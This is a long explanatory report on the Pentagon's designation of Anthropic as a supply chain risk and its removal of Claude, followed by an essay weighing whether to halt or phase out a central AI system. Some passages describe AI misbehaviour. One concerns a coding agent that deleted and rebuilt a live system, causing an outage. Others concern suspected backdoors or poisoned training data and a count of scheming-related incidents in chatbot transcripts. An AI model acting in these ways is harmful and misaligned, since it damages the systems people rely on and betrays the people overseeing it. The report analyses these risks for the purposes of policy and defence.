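The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both bans were already in force when the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared the company to support top secret projects, after 18 months of vetting.

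From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged draft contract terms by email. The court found that these private negotiations were respectful throughout. The two sides were blunter in public, where Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

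Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since compulsion would mean that Claude was too important to lose, even though Hegseth was also prepared to treat it as too dangerous to keep. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

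### The orders

At 3.47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to stop and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation in his own post. He also barred any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

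Several civilian agencies stopped using Claude within hours or days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. On 2 March the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", although the president had already ordered them to stop. An administrator can block an online tool in minutes. The court record does not show how well these agencies did their work afterwards.

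The Pentagon prepared its formal justification after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated Monday 2 March, the next working day, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, or by 1 September. Defence contractors also had to stop using them in Pentagon work.

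### How to replace a model in use

Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. Public documents do not show how much help the company gave. The offer still made the removal easier than it would have been if the supplier had refused to cooperate, because Anthropic's engineers knew how the existing tools worked.

The Pentagon has not published its removal plan. The missile analysts from the earlier example would have to go through roughly these steps:

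1. *Find every use.* The agency lists each tool that sends requests to Claude, including tools that it bought from contractors.
2. *Accredit a substitute.* The new model needs approved hosting on the classified network, and staff must test it there.
3. *Swap the model inside Maven.* Engineers connect the new model to the platform, ask it the questions that analysts have been asking Claude, and compare the answers. Then they redirect live requests to it. The images, access rules and screens can stay as they are.
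4. *Rebuild the workflows.* Each team rewrites its prompts and retests the programs that use the model's output, such as the one that puts vehicles on a map.
5. *Retrain the users.* Analysts learn how to phrase requests for the new model and what mistakes it tends to make.
6. *Delete Claude.* Administrators remove the installed copy once nothing depends on it.

Accreditation limited how soon the other companies could start. The Pentagon did not announce its agreements with eight companies for classified networks until May, more than two months into the six-month removal period, and some companies were still settling the details. Replacing the model inside Maven seems to have gone faster. Vincent reported that Michael told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", but that about 10% of the classified work still had to move.

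Rebuilding and retesting workflows was probably the slowest step, and it was the main reason for the estimate of up to 18 months that Pentagon users gave Capacity. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, said in a BBC report on MyJoyOnline that the delay showed that models like Claude are "not just plug and play". But the removal took less than half as long as the users had estimated.

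The last tenth of the work doesn't seem to have been unusually slow. If 90% moved in the first 195 days, the rest would have taken about 22 more days at the same average pace, ending on 2 October. The Pentagon said on 5 October that the work was done. This is only a rough check, since Michael did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks.

Contractors had to make the same change. Trade associations told the district court that Claude's work was built into some of their members' products and that the government had given no clear guidance on what to do. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model for its contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Companies therefore bore some of the cost of the removal, which does not appear in any Pentagon figure.

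### What users thought of the replacements

There is little public evidence about the replacements. Michael reported second-hand that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT. But a former senior defence official told the BBC that there had been "concern with moving beyond Anthropic to OpenAI" when Hegseth gave the order, and Air Force Times had also found staff and contractors reluctant to give Claude up. These accounts may all be accurate, since users could have been reluctant to switch and later preferred the replacement.

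Michael's comparison may also have favoured the newcomers. Once the removal had begun, the Pentagon had little reason to install new versions of Claude. Maven's users may have been comparing a recent ChatGPT with a Claude model that was at least six months old. In that case they could reasonably prefer ChatGPT, but their preference would be weak evidence of which company makes the better model.

An official told Vincent that Claude at home was far faster than government systems. The official was talking about GenAI.mil, so the complaint is weak evidence about the models that replaced Claude on classified networks.

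### Conflicting accounts of when use stopped

The BBC report appeared on 5 October, after the Pentagon answered the broadcaster's questions. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael discussed the subject again in a CNBC interview in November.

| Date | Who | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September | Emil Michael | About 90% of classified work had moved, all of Maven had moved months earlier, and the rest would follow by the end of the month |
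| Week before 5 October | People who spoke to the BBC | Staff still used Claude for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran |
| 5 October | Pentagon statement | The department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" |
| 20 November | Emil Michael | The Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the uses that Anthropic refuses |

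Michael said little use of Claude was left, while the BBC's sources said officials still used it widely and considered it a critical tool for sorting information. Their accounts of Maven may conflict less than they appear to. The BBC's sources said Claude was embedded in Maven and officials had used it there, but the report doesn't clearly date that use to late September. Engineers could also have moved most of Maven's users off Claude while leaving a few older workflows connected to it.

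Both accounts have weaknesses. Michael was responsible for the transition and a party to the dispute. The BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, and they included former officials and contractors who may have seen only part of the department. But their accounts were consistent, and the Pentagon did not announce that it had stopped using Claude until after the BBC asked. Most likely, the move was well advanced in September and some of the remaining users were doing important work.

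If use ended on 5 October, the Pentagon missed Hegseth's deadline by 39 days. That date is in some doubt because, when a CNBC interviewer asked Michael in November whether the department was using Claude at all, he listed the purposes for which it was not using Claude.

### The exception for Mythos

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, but the White House let it keep using Anthropic's Mythos model, partly because its classified networks lacked the chips to run the newest versions of ChatGPT. On 17 April, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed possible collaboration. According to news reports in the court record, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and NASA and the NSA were starting to deploy it. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees used Claude tools, including Mythos, throughout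 the dispute.

In May, Michael defended the exception on CNBC. According to Freedom Bunker, he called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it was so good at finding and repairing software weaknesses. Two months earlier, he had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in his memo.

The exception makes little sense if the Pentagon feared sabotage. A tampered model that searches secret networks for weaknesses could do enormous damage by hiding a flaw from the engineers who need to repair it. The exception is easier to understand if the Pentagon mainly objected to Anthropic's usage policy, because the policy's two bans hardly affect such searches. The Pentagon may also have judged that the benefit outweighed the risk, but that would mean it could manage the risk without excluding the company completely.

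The Pentagon's statement of 5 October, as the BBC and MeriTalk quoted it, does not mention the NSA. Outsiders can't tell whether the exception had ended by then or whether the department did not count it.

### Two supply chain laws

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Passed in 2010 to protect Pentagon networks from attacks through suppliers | Part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
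| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Includes the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Effect on Anthropic | Shut it out of purchases for national security systems | Bars it from Pentagon work, including as a subcontractor |
| Court | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
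| Outcome | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September by two votes to one |

Neither law covers everything that Trump and Hegseth announced. Section 3252 doesn't allow the defence secretary to exclude a company from other agencies, or to forbid contractors to deal with it in their private business. The government conceded in court that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic, although he never withdrew it.

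### Judge Lin's rulings

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the California court temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under section 3252. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. She thought the measures looked like punishment. Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors.

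The order did not interrupt the removal. Lin (2026) stated that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could move to other suppliers by lawful means. The designation under section 4713 also remained in force. The California case was therefore mainly about what else the government could do to Anthropic, such as driving away its other customers, and never threatened the Pentagon's power to stop using the model.

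On 27 August, six months after Hegseth's post, Lin ruled in her final judgment that the government had breached the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric" in his post, and Michael had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo. The government replied that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. Lin found no evidence for this. Anthropic's restrictions had applied for two years, and nobody in the government had recorded a concern about supply chain risk before the dispute became public.

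She also held that the designation did not fit section 3252, which is aimed at covert acts by an adversary, not at a company that openly insists on its terms. She also found that Hegseth had not followed the required procedure. The law requires the secretary to explain to Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work, but his letters contained no such explanation. The Pentagon's rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He told the court that a reorganisation had given his office responsibility for AI.

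A negotiator who wants better terms has a reason to conclude that the other side is dangerous, so people who read his assessment can't easily separate the evidence from the bargaining. Because of this procedural fault, outsiders may have more trouble believing the Pentagon if it later finds a real defect in a supplier's model.

Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not done enough to prove it. She still permanently blocked the designation, but again left the Pentagon free to choose a different supplier, MeriTalk reported.

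### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

Anthropic asked the appeals court in Washington to suspend the designation under section 4713 while it considered the case. The court refused on 8 April. In the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), three judges declined to say who was likely to win and compared the harm each side might suffer. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained vital AI technology during a war.

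The judges did not want to make the Pentagon prolong its dealings with an "unwanted vendor" in the middle of a conflict. The Pentagon was still using Claude in that conflict by choice, but the judges were reluctant to limit its freedom to decide when to stop, as a suspension would have done.

At a hearing in May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic might be enough to justify the designation. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". The third, Karen Henderson, strongly criticised Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

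Katsas and Rao upheld the designation on 25 September. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes their reasoning. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after installation. The majority found it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory influence it through updates. They also cited requests that Claude had refused, though Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

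Anthropic argued that the law requires malice. The majority disagreed, reading "manipulate" as a neutral word for handling or controlling a product, so that a supplier's motive does not matter. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* takes the passage on this reading from the company's later petition. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, had made a similar argument to the court. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

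That describes dependence accurately. A supplier's good intentions don't help an analyst who loses her model in the middle of an operation. But the same risk applies to every advanced AI developer, as Anthropic's lawyer had argued in July, so the argument supports having a fallback more than excluding one company.

Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can't switch off an installed copy of Claude, so this fear is more plausible if it refers to a model refusing a request because of its training.

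Henderson dissented. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, write that she argued Anthropic "did fall within" the law's definition of a supply chain risk. That would have been a reason to join the majority, so the summary probably omits the word "not" by mistake. Her remarks in May also suggest that she thought the definition did not cover the company.

The two courts could read the statutes differently without contradicting each other, because one law refers to subversion by an adversary and the other to manipulation. Their views of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, but the D.C. Circuit's majority rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority also thought that hearing Anthropic beforehand would not have changed Hegseth's decision, while Lin, ruling on the other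 designation, was unwilling to assume that.

### After the removal

The September ruling keeps Anthropic out of Pentagon work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the ban as an active requirement and to check for both direct and indirect uses of Claude. It also warns that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its aims. The companies that replaced Anthropic therefore have a reason to avoid public arguments with the Pentagon, even about real weaknesses in their models.

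On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026), though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. The court had made no public decision on the request by 20 November.

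The government's earlier appeal against Lin's March order is also unresolved. The appeals court in California paused it at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

Anthropic's relations with the White House improved sooner than those with the Pentagon. Trump met Amodei twice in the week before the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude, and called him "fantastic". But on 20 November, Michael said that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. That list is much broader than the two bans in the court record. He may have been describing the company's ordinary commercial terms, or interpreting the two bans broadly.

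Anthropic had told the California court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Its shares began trading the day before Michael's interview, and CNBC put the company's value at almost $2 trillion. The measures may still have cost Anthropic those billions, but they had not crippled it. A smaller supplier might not have survived them.

### If the model had been at fault

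In his March memo, Michael warned that Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors. Yet the Pentagon kept the model for seven months and used it in a war. One explanation is that its leaders did not believe the warning, and Lin treated the inconsistency between their words and actions as evidence of this. Another, which may also be correct, is that they had no adequate substitute. Michael's account supports this, since he says the leaders had been alarmed to discover how much they relied on one model.

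The Pentagon wanted to get rid of a supplier, and a phase-out worked reasonably well for that because the old model could safely keep running while engineers prepared its successors. If the Pentagon had found a real backdoor on 27 February, the same phase-out would have left a compromised model helping with intelligence during the war. Stopping at once would have left most staff on classified networks without an advanced language model the day before the war began. Because the Pentagon did not stop at once, the removal provides no evidence of how much disruption a sudden halt would have caused.

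If the Pentagon had removed Claude because of a fault such as a backdoor, analysts would also have had to recheck the summaries and briefs that Claude had helped to write while they learned to use its replacement. The Pentagon had no known reason to distrust that work. Michael told the court in March that the department was auditing its Anthropic systems for malicious or unintended changes, and by August the government had not claimed to have found any.

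The seven months are a useful measure of how long it takes to replace an AI system, but staff who believed that the old model was dangerous might have moved faster and accepted more disruption. A smaller agency with a hostile supplier could take longer, because the Pentagon had a large budget, several rivals competing for the work and a supplier that had offered to help.

Michael said that the transition had "been great", but the Pentagon has published no figures on errors or delays before and after it. The phase-out was a good opportunity to collect them. For months, engineers could have given Claude and its replacements the same intercepts and had linguists check the cases where the translations differed. If they did, the Pentagon knows much more than the public about what it lost or gained by switching.

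## The arguments for and against halting a central system

Emil Michael warned in March 2026 that Claude could contain backdoors, and the Pentagon then used it for another seven months. An agency that believed such a warning might have stopped at once. The case for an immediate halt has four premises:

- The system carries a grave risk.
- The agency can't remove that risk while the system is running.
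- Delay makes leaving harder.
- The agency can bear the loss from stopping.

Someone who rejects part of the case for halting a central system will usually prefer a milder step. If the risk is small, there is little reason to halt. If engineers can repair the system while it is in use, they should do that first. If delay does no harm, the agency can wait for better evidence. If the agency can't cope with losing the system all at once, it needs to phase it out.

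### A grave risk

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, has argued since 2024 that commercial models do not belong in intelligence and targeting. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) concluded that the armed forces may have to keep their AI separate from commercial models altogether. These models learn from text that anyone can post on the web, and from ratings by workers whom no agency has vetted. Nobody can trace all of this material to its source, so an adversary could have planted something in it. The models have also absorbed personal data about civilians, which an adversary could extract and use to find or watch people.

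Khlaaf and her co-authors quote Jane Rathbun, the Navy's chief information officer, who called commercial models "not recommended for operational use cases". A month after the paper appeared, Anthropic and Palantir announced that Claude was available for work with secret data.

According to Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* (2024), general-purpose models do well where a false alarm does little harm, as in a list of people who might buy a product. In a search for military targets, a false alarm can kill an innocent person. The article includes Israel's Lavender among these models and cites a reported error rate of nearly 10%. But Khlaaf and her co-authors state that Lavender is not a general-purpose model, so its error rate is weak evidence about GPT or Claude.

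The institute's later work focuses on how errors build up. AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* is a visual project about AI in war, made with the monitoring group Airwars. Discussing it in a Democracy Now! interview of the same title, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, explained that armed forces link several flawed algorithms, each working from the output of others. If three linked steps are each right 90% of the time, and a mistake at any step spoils the result, the result is right only about 73% of the time.

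Khlaaf cited an error in Gaza that the Associated Press had uncovered. A model translating intercepted Arabic confused a payment with a "payload", which led to people being added to a target list before somebody caught the mistake. She also put the accuracy and reliability of these systems at 30 to 60%, but she gave no source, and one range can't describe tasks as different as translating a call and identifying a vehicle.

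Anthropic says its models are too unreliable for weapons that attack without a human decision. In a piece for the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf replies that they must then also be too unreliable to advise the people who make such decisions, because those people tend to approve whatever the machine suggests. Her conclusion follows only if those people rarely catch mistakes. A linguist who listens to the original recording can catch them, but an officer with 45 seconds to decide may not.

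Direct published replies to *Mind the Gap* are hard to find, but several writers dispute parts of the wider argument. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* replies to critics that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders decide. That is a fair account of the procedure, but Khlaaf's objection is about how carefully people follow it under pressure.

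It is also hard to show that AI caused a particular death. After the strike on the Iranian school, many people suspected AI targeting, but CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* notes that later reporting pointed to outdated intelligence. Khlaaf herself says the cause is unclear. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* argues that AI amplified existing failures in the armed forces using it, and made those forces kill civilians faster. If so, halting the AI might slow the harm without ending it.

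Supporters expect AI to reduce civilian deaths because faster processing and better pattern recognition should mean fewer human errors and closer compliance with the laws of war. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) summarises this case, then questions it. Supporters include people who campaign for civilians, such as Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, who thinks AI could help "militaries improve their track record on civilian casualties" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*). The campaign group Article 36 counters that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm civilians have actually suffered, and that so far the technology has brought more attacks with little human evaluation.

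Comparing the same kind of targeting with and without AI could settle much of this, but no armed force has published the figures. The premise is strongest for targeting, where even a low error rate can kill people. The "payload" mistake began as a translation, so tasks that look safer, such as translation and sorting, also carry risk. An agency therefore has to judge a task's risk by what people do with the result.

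### Repairing a system in use

Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on states to halt the use of AI in targeting. Its signatories say that no technical or procedural fix, including human review and built-in guardrails, can currently prevent the harm. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that an attacker may be able to get past any safeguard a developer adds later, because researchers keep finding attacks that work on many models.

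But an agency can often reduce a risk without changing the model. If the missile analysts discover that their system confuses "crane" with "launcher", they can send every passage containing either word to a linguist and keep using the system for everything else. Administrators can also block an agent from certain files, and managers can forbid one task. An adjustment was enough to solve the CDC's problem with refused prompts.

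Such repairs work when the agency knows what is wrong. If it suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger, it can't tell which passages to send to the linguist. Someone also has to test whether the repair worked. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had recently halved its operational testing office, and that four commercial models would probably not meet the usual standards for critical military systems. Newer models have since replaced those four, but they also need testing.

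If no fix exists for any language model, replacing Claude with GPT would not remove the risk. Khlaaf and her co-authors say that even a model built only for the military would make mistakes and could leak its training data. Their argument therefore supports ending particular uses of AI, such as choosing targets, more than it supports changing suppliers. They do not call for halting systems already in operation.

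Some companies propose narrower models. Jason Rathje, a former Air Force acquisitions officer who now runs the AI company webAI's public-sector business, told Defense One (2026) that armed forces often need systems tuned for a specific task, such as planning maintenance. He has a commercial interest in that view. A model built for one task should be easier to test than one used for hundreds, but an agency would have to replace a general-purpose system with several narrow ones, each with its own accreditation.

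### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, society can still change or stop it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his account of what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

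*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology is still changing, so its effects become clear only after people have deployed it widely. Bollinger and colleagues give a small example from December 2025, when Amazon's cloud business asked a coding agent to fix a routine bug. The agent deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

A technology becomes harder to control as other work adapts to it, a process Collingridge called entrenchment. Bollinger and her co-authors imagine a defence ministry that lets an AI agent manage military supplies. After six months, staff can't override the agent without disrupting operations. During a battle, they discover that it has left forward positions undersupplied, and by then the ministry can't quickly return to its old arrangements.

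Collingridge also described a "hedging circle", using energy as his example. Planners expect demand to grow and build more power stations, consumers use the extra power, and the growth seems to confirm the forecast. An agency could similarly buy computing capacity for AI because it expects more use, see its offices add workflows because the capacity is there, and then cite the higher usage to justify buying more. Genus and Stirling write that people with an interest in an established technology can also shield it from criticism. Official secrecy makes that easier.

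The objection to this premise is that time can also make leaving easier, as rivals improve and more of their models gain accreditation. In the earlier example, an agency with eight workflows needed 30 weeks to replace its system, with 22 weeks for choosing and accrediting a new one and eight for reconnecting the workflows. If the agency waits a year and adds a workflow every month, it will have 20 workflows and need 42 weeks. But if it also chooses and accredits a second model during that year, it will need only the 20 weeks of reconnecting work, ten fewer than it needed at the start, even though it uses the system more.

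Delay is therefore dangerous mainly when the agency does nothing to prepare. Critics of Collingridge similarly argue that his contrast between early and late control is too simple, since people can shape a technology throughout its development. Collingridge himself advised keeping other options open and preferring choices where mistakes are quick to discover and easy to correct, rather than banning technologies early.

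### A loss the agency can bear

Earlier halts of intelligence programmes give this premise some support, because officials often predicted disasters and no public evidence of them later appeared. But those programmes did narrower jobs than a central system does, and in several cases the work continued elsewhere.

If a mission depends on the system, then by definition an immediate halt leaves a gap longer than the agency can tolerate, so the halt causes a loss that the agency has already judged unacceptable. Growing use therefore supports the claim that leaving will become harder, but it also makes it less likely that the agency can manage without the system now.

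That judgment may be wrong, though, because officials estimate tolerable downtime and may overestimate the value of a system they chose. An agency can also reduce its loss by covering only the most urgent work. The five linguists in the missile example would need about twelve weeks to transcribe and translate all 600 hours of calls. The most important tenth would take them six working days, about as long as the analysts can wait. Choosing that tenth without the model would be difficult, although the phone numbers and dates of the calls would help.

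Even a correct estimate of the loss from halting a central system isn't enough to decide whether to halt it, because a loss that would be unacceptable in normal times can still be smaller than the harm from continuing to run the system.

### The case for keeping the system running

The most serious argument for continuing is that a missed warning could kill people. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast that AI can cut processes that took hours or even days to seconds. If the missile analysts lose their system, an intercepted call about a launch might wait a week for a linguist.

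Critics answer that speed is worth little without accuracy. Khlaaf called speed "a cover for indiscriminate targeting" in a comment to NBC News that the AI Now Institute lists among its press coverage. If an officer is wrong 10% of the time at any speed, deciding on 80 targets an hour instead of 30 raises the number of wrong decisions from three an hour to eight. This objection is much weaker for warnings, because a rough translation today lets an analyst check the recording, while a perfect one next week may be useless.

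A second concern is that a halt would give rivals an advantage. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said at SpaceX that "we will win this race by becoming an AI-first warfighting force". An adversary that learned of a halt could also exploit it, as the NSA's director feared in January 2000. But the need for good AI in a race doesn't show that an agency should keep a particular system. If a rival has tampered with the model, continuing to use it helps the rival. Collingridge thought that competition makes people worse at noticing alternatives, because everyone concentrates on improving the same technology.

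The replacement for a halted system could be worse. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October 2026 that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute for Claude. They added that the Pentagon's agreements with other companies appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. For people who wanted the limits on surveillance that Claude's supplier had insisted on, this change was for the worse. The Pentagon would call it an improvement, because it believes that elected officials should set those limits.

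If an agency withdraws an approved tool from its unclassified network without replacing it, some staff may also turn to public chatbots. Khlaaf and her co-authors report that Craig Martell, then a senior Pentagon AI official, warned that typing something into a public AI tool is like publishing it. An agency can reduce this risk by blocking such tools or providing a weaker approved one.

Finally, a government can use the power to halt a system to punish its supplier. Judge Lin found that the US government had done this to Anthropic, although the D.C. Circuit's majority rejected the claim of retaliation. Suppliers who fear this may stop reporting faults or objecting to dangerous uses. This is a good reason to limit the power, but an agency that couldn't halt a system at all would have to keep running one it knew to be unsafe. One useful test is whether the agency would do the same to a supplier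 it was on good terms with. If a fault would justify removing any company's model, a dispute with the supplier doesn't make the removal improper. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic looks weak on this test, because the Pentagon's argument about updates applies to every advanced AI developer.

### An immediate halt or a phase-out

Suppose an agency has decided to replace a system, and the successor will be ready in seven months. It can stop the old system today and work by hand until then, or keep using it during a phase-out. All the numbers that follow are invented. Let

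- *v* be the value of using the system for a month instead of working by hand
- *h* be the harm if the feared failure happens
- *p* be the chance that it happens in a given month.

On average, another month of use is worth *v* − *p* × *h*. An immediate halt is better when the expected harm is larger than the value:

*p* × *h* > *v*, or *p* > *v* ÷ *h*

If a month of use is worth 1 and the harm is 100, the threshold is a 1% chance of harm a month. At 3%, the expected harm is 3 a month, which exceeds the value by 2, so a seven-month phase-out would lose 14. At 0.2%, the same phase-out would gain 5.6. If the value, harm and chance stay the same, a longer phase-out makes the gain or loss larger but does not change which option is better.

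The result depends on whose harm the agency counts. Suppose 90 of the 100 units of harm would fall on civilians in another country. An agency that counts only the 10 units that would fall on its own country would set the threshold at 10% and keep running a system it should have stopped.

The agency can also do the calculation separately for each task. Suppose the system's monthly value is 1 and a failure would cause 100 units of harm. Translation provides 0.7 of the value and would cause 10 units of the harm, while suggesting targets provides 0.3 of the value and would cause the other 90. If the chance of failure is 0.5% a month, the system as a whole is worth keeping, because the expected harm is 0.5, less than its value of 1. But the expected harm from suggesting targets is 0.45, more than the 0.3 that task is worth. The agency does best to stop using the system to suggest targets and keep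 using it to translate.

A central AI system becomes more valuable during a war, so officials may conclude that they can't halt it. But a failure may also do more harm in wartime.

| Situation | Monthly value | Harm from a failure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 1 | 100 | 1% a month |
| War, value rises more than harm | 5 | 200 | 2.5% a month |
| War, harm rises more than value | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% a month |

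The chance of failure may also be higher in wartime, because a state that had planted a backdoor might save it for a war, when it would do the most damage. Someone who fears sabotage and someone who fears an ordinary software fault can therefore disagree about whether to halt the system during a war.

Nobody can measure most of these risks precisely. Bollinger and her co-authors cite a project that found 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behaviour in more than 183,000 chatbot transcripts that users had made public. An agency can't work out its monthly risk by dividing one figure by the other, because people choose which conversations to share and an agency uses its models differently. A year without a failure is also weak evidence that the risk is low, since a system with a 3% monthly chance of failure, three times the peacetime threshold, has a 69% chance of getting through a year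 without one.

The agency can still base its decision on a suspicion. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a backdoor, and that a backdoor would have a 20% chance of causing the harm in any month. The risk is then 2% a month, which is above the threshold, so the agency should stop using the system. If a week of tests would certainly reveal a backdoor, a suspension is better than a permanent halt, because there is a 90% chance that the agency can safely switch the system back on. But if the tests would find only half of all backdoors, a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 10% to about 5.3%. The monthly risk is then about 1.05%, still slightly above the threshold, so the suspension should continue. A suspension is therefore most useful when the agency has a test whose result could change its decision.

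The comparison so far assumes that an agency that stops at once will wait seven months for a properly tested replacement, but it may be tempted to install an untested one sooner. Suppose the monthly risk is 2% with the old system and 3% with an untested successor that could start after two months.

| Choice | Result over seven months |
|---|---|
| Stop now and work by hand | 0 |
| Keep the old system until the successor is ready | −7 |
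| Stop now and use the untested successor for the last five months | −10 |

Halting the system is the best choice if the agency can tolerate an interruption in the system's work, but the worst if the agency would replace it with something more dangerous. Before ordering an immediate halt, the agency should decide who will take over the work the next day.

### Which halt each ground supports

An agency can weigh some risks against benefits, but it can't justify unlawful use that way, because a search that the law forbids remains forbidden however valuable the results are. The reason for a halt should affect how much of the system stops and how fast.

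| Ground | Halt it normally supports | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful use | Immediate suspension of that use | The whole system should stop if the agency can't separate the unlawful use from the rest |
| Proven unreliability | Suspension of the affected tasks until tests show that a repair works | A phase-out if repairs keep failing |
| Suspected compromise | Immediate suspension of the model in every tool that runs on it | Dismantling if investigators confirm the suspicion |
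| Dispute with the supplier | Phase-out | A faster exit if the supplier can switch the system off |
| Dependence itself | Usually no halt | A phase-out if the agency knows that it will have to leave |

An order to halt unlawful use should ban the activity itself, whichever product the agency uses, because moving a forbidden search to another company's model still breaks the law. This matters most for the life-and-death decisions that Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists, such as choosing targets and judging how much civilian harm an attack may cause. The agency may also have to delete what the unlawful use produced, once no court or inspector needs it as evidence.

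An agency can most easily match its response to the problem when a system has been proven unreliable, because it knows something about how large the problem is. If tests show that a model mistranslates one dialect, linguists can take over that dialect while the model continues with the others. The agency should compare the model's error rate with that of the people who would replace it. A model that gets 8% of passages wrong may be better than an exhausted linguist who gets 12% wrong.

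An agency that suspects its model has been compromised should halt it more broadly, and on weaker evidence, than it would for other problems. The agency doesn't know which tasks the tampering affects, so it may not be safe to keep using the model even for tasks that seem unaffected. When it takes the model out of service, it should keep a sealed copy for investigators. It should also avoid switching straight to another model from the same developer, which may have the same flaw. Because a false alarm would be very disruptive, people who gain nothing from removing the supplier should assess the evidence.

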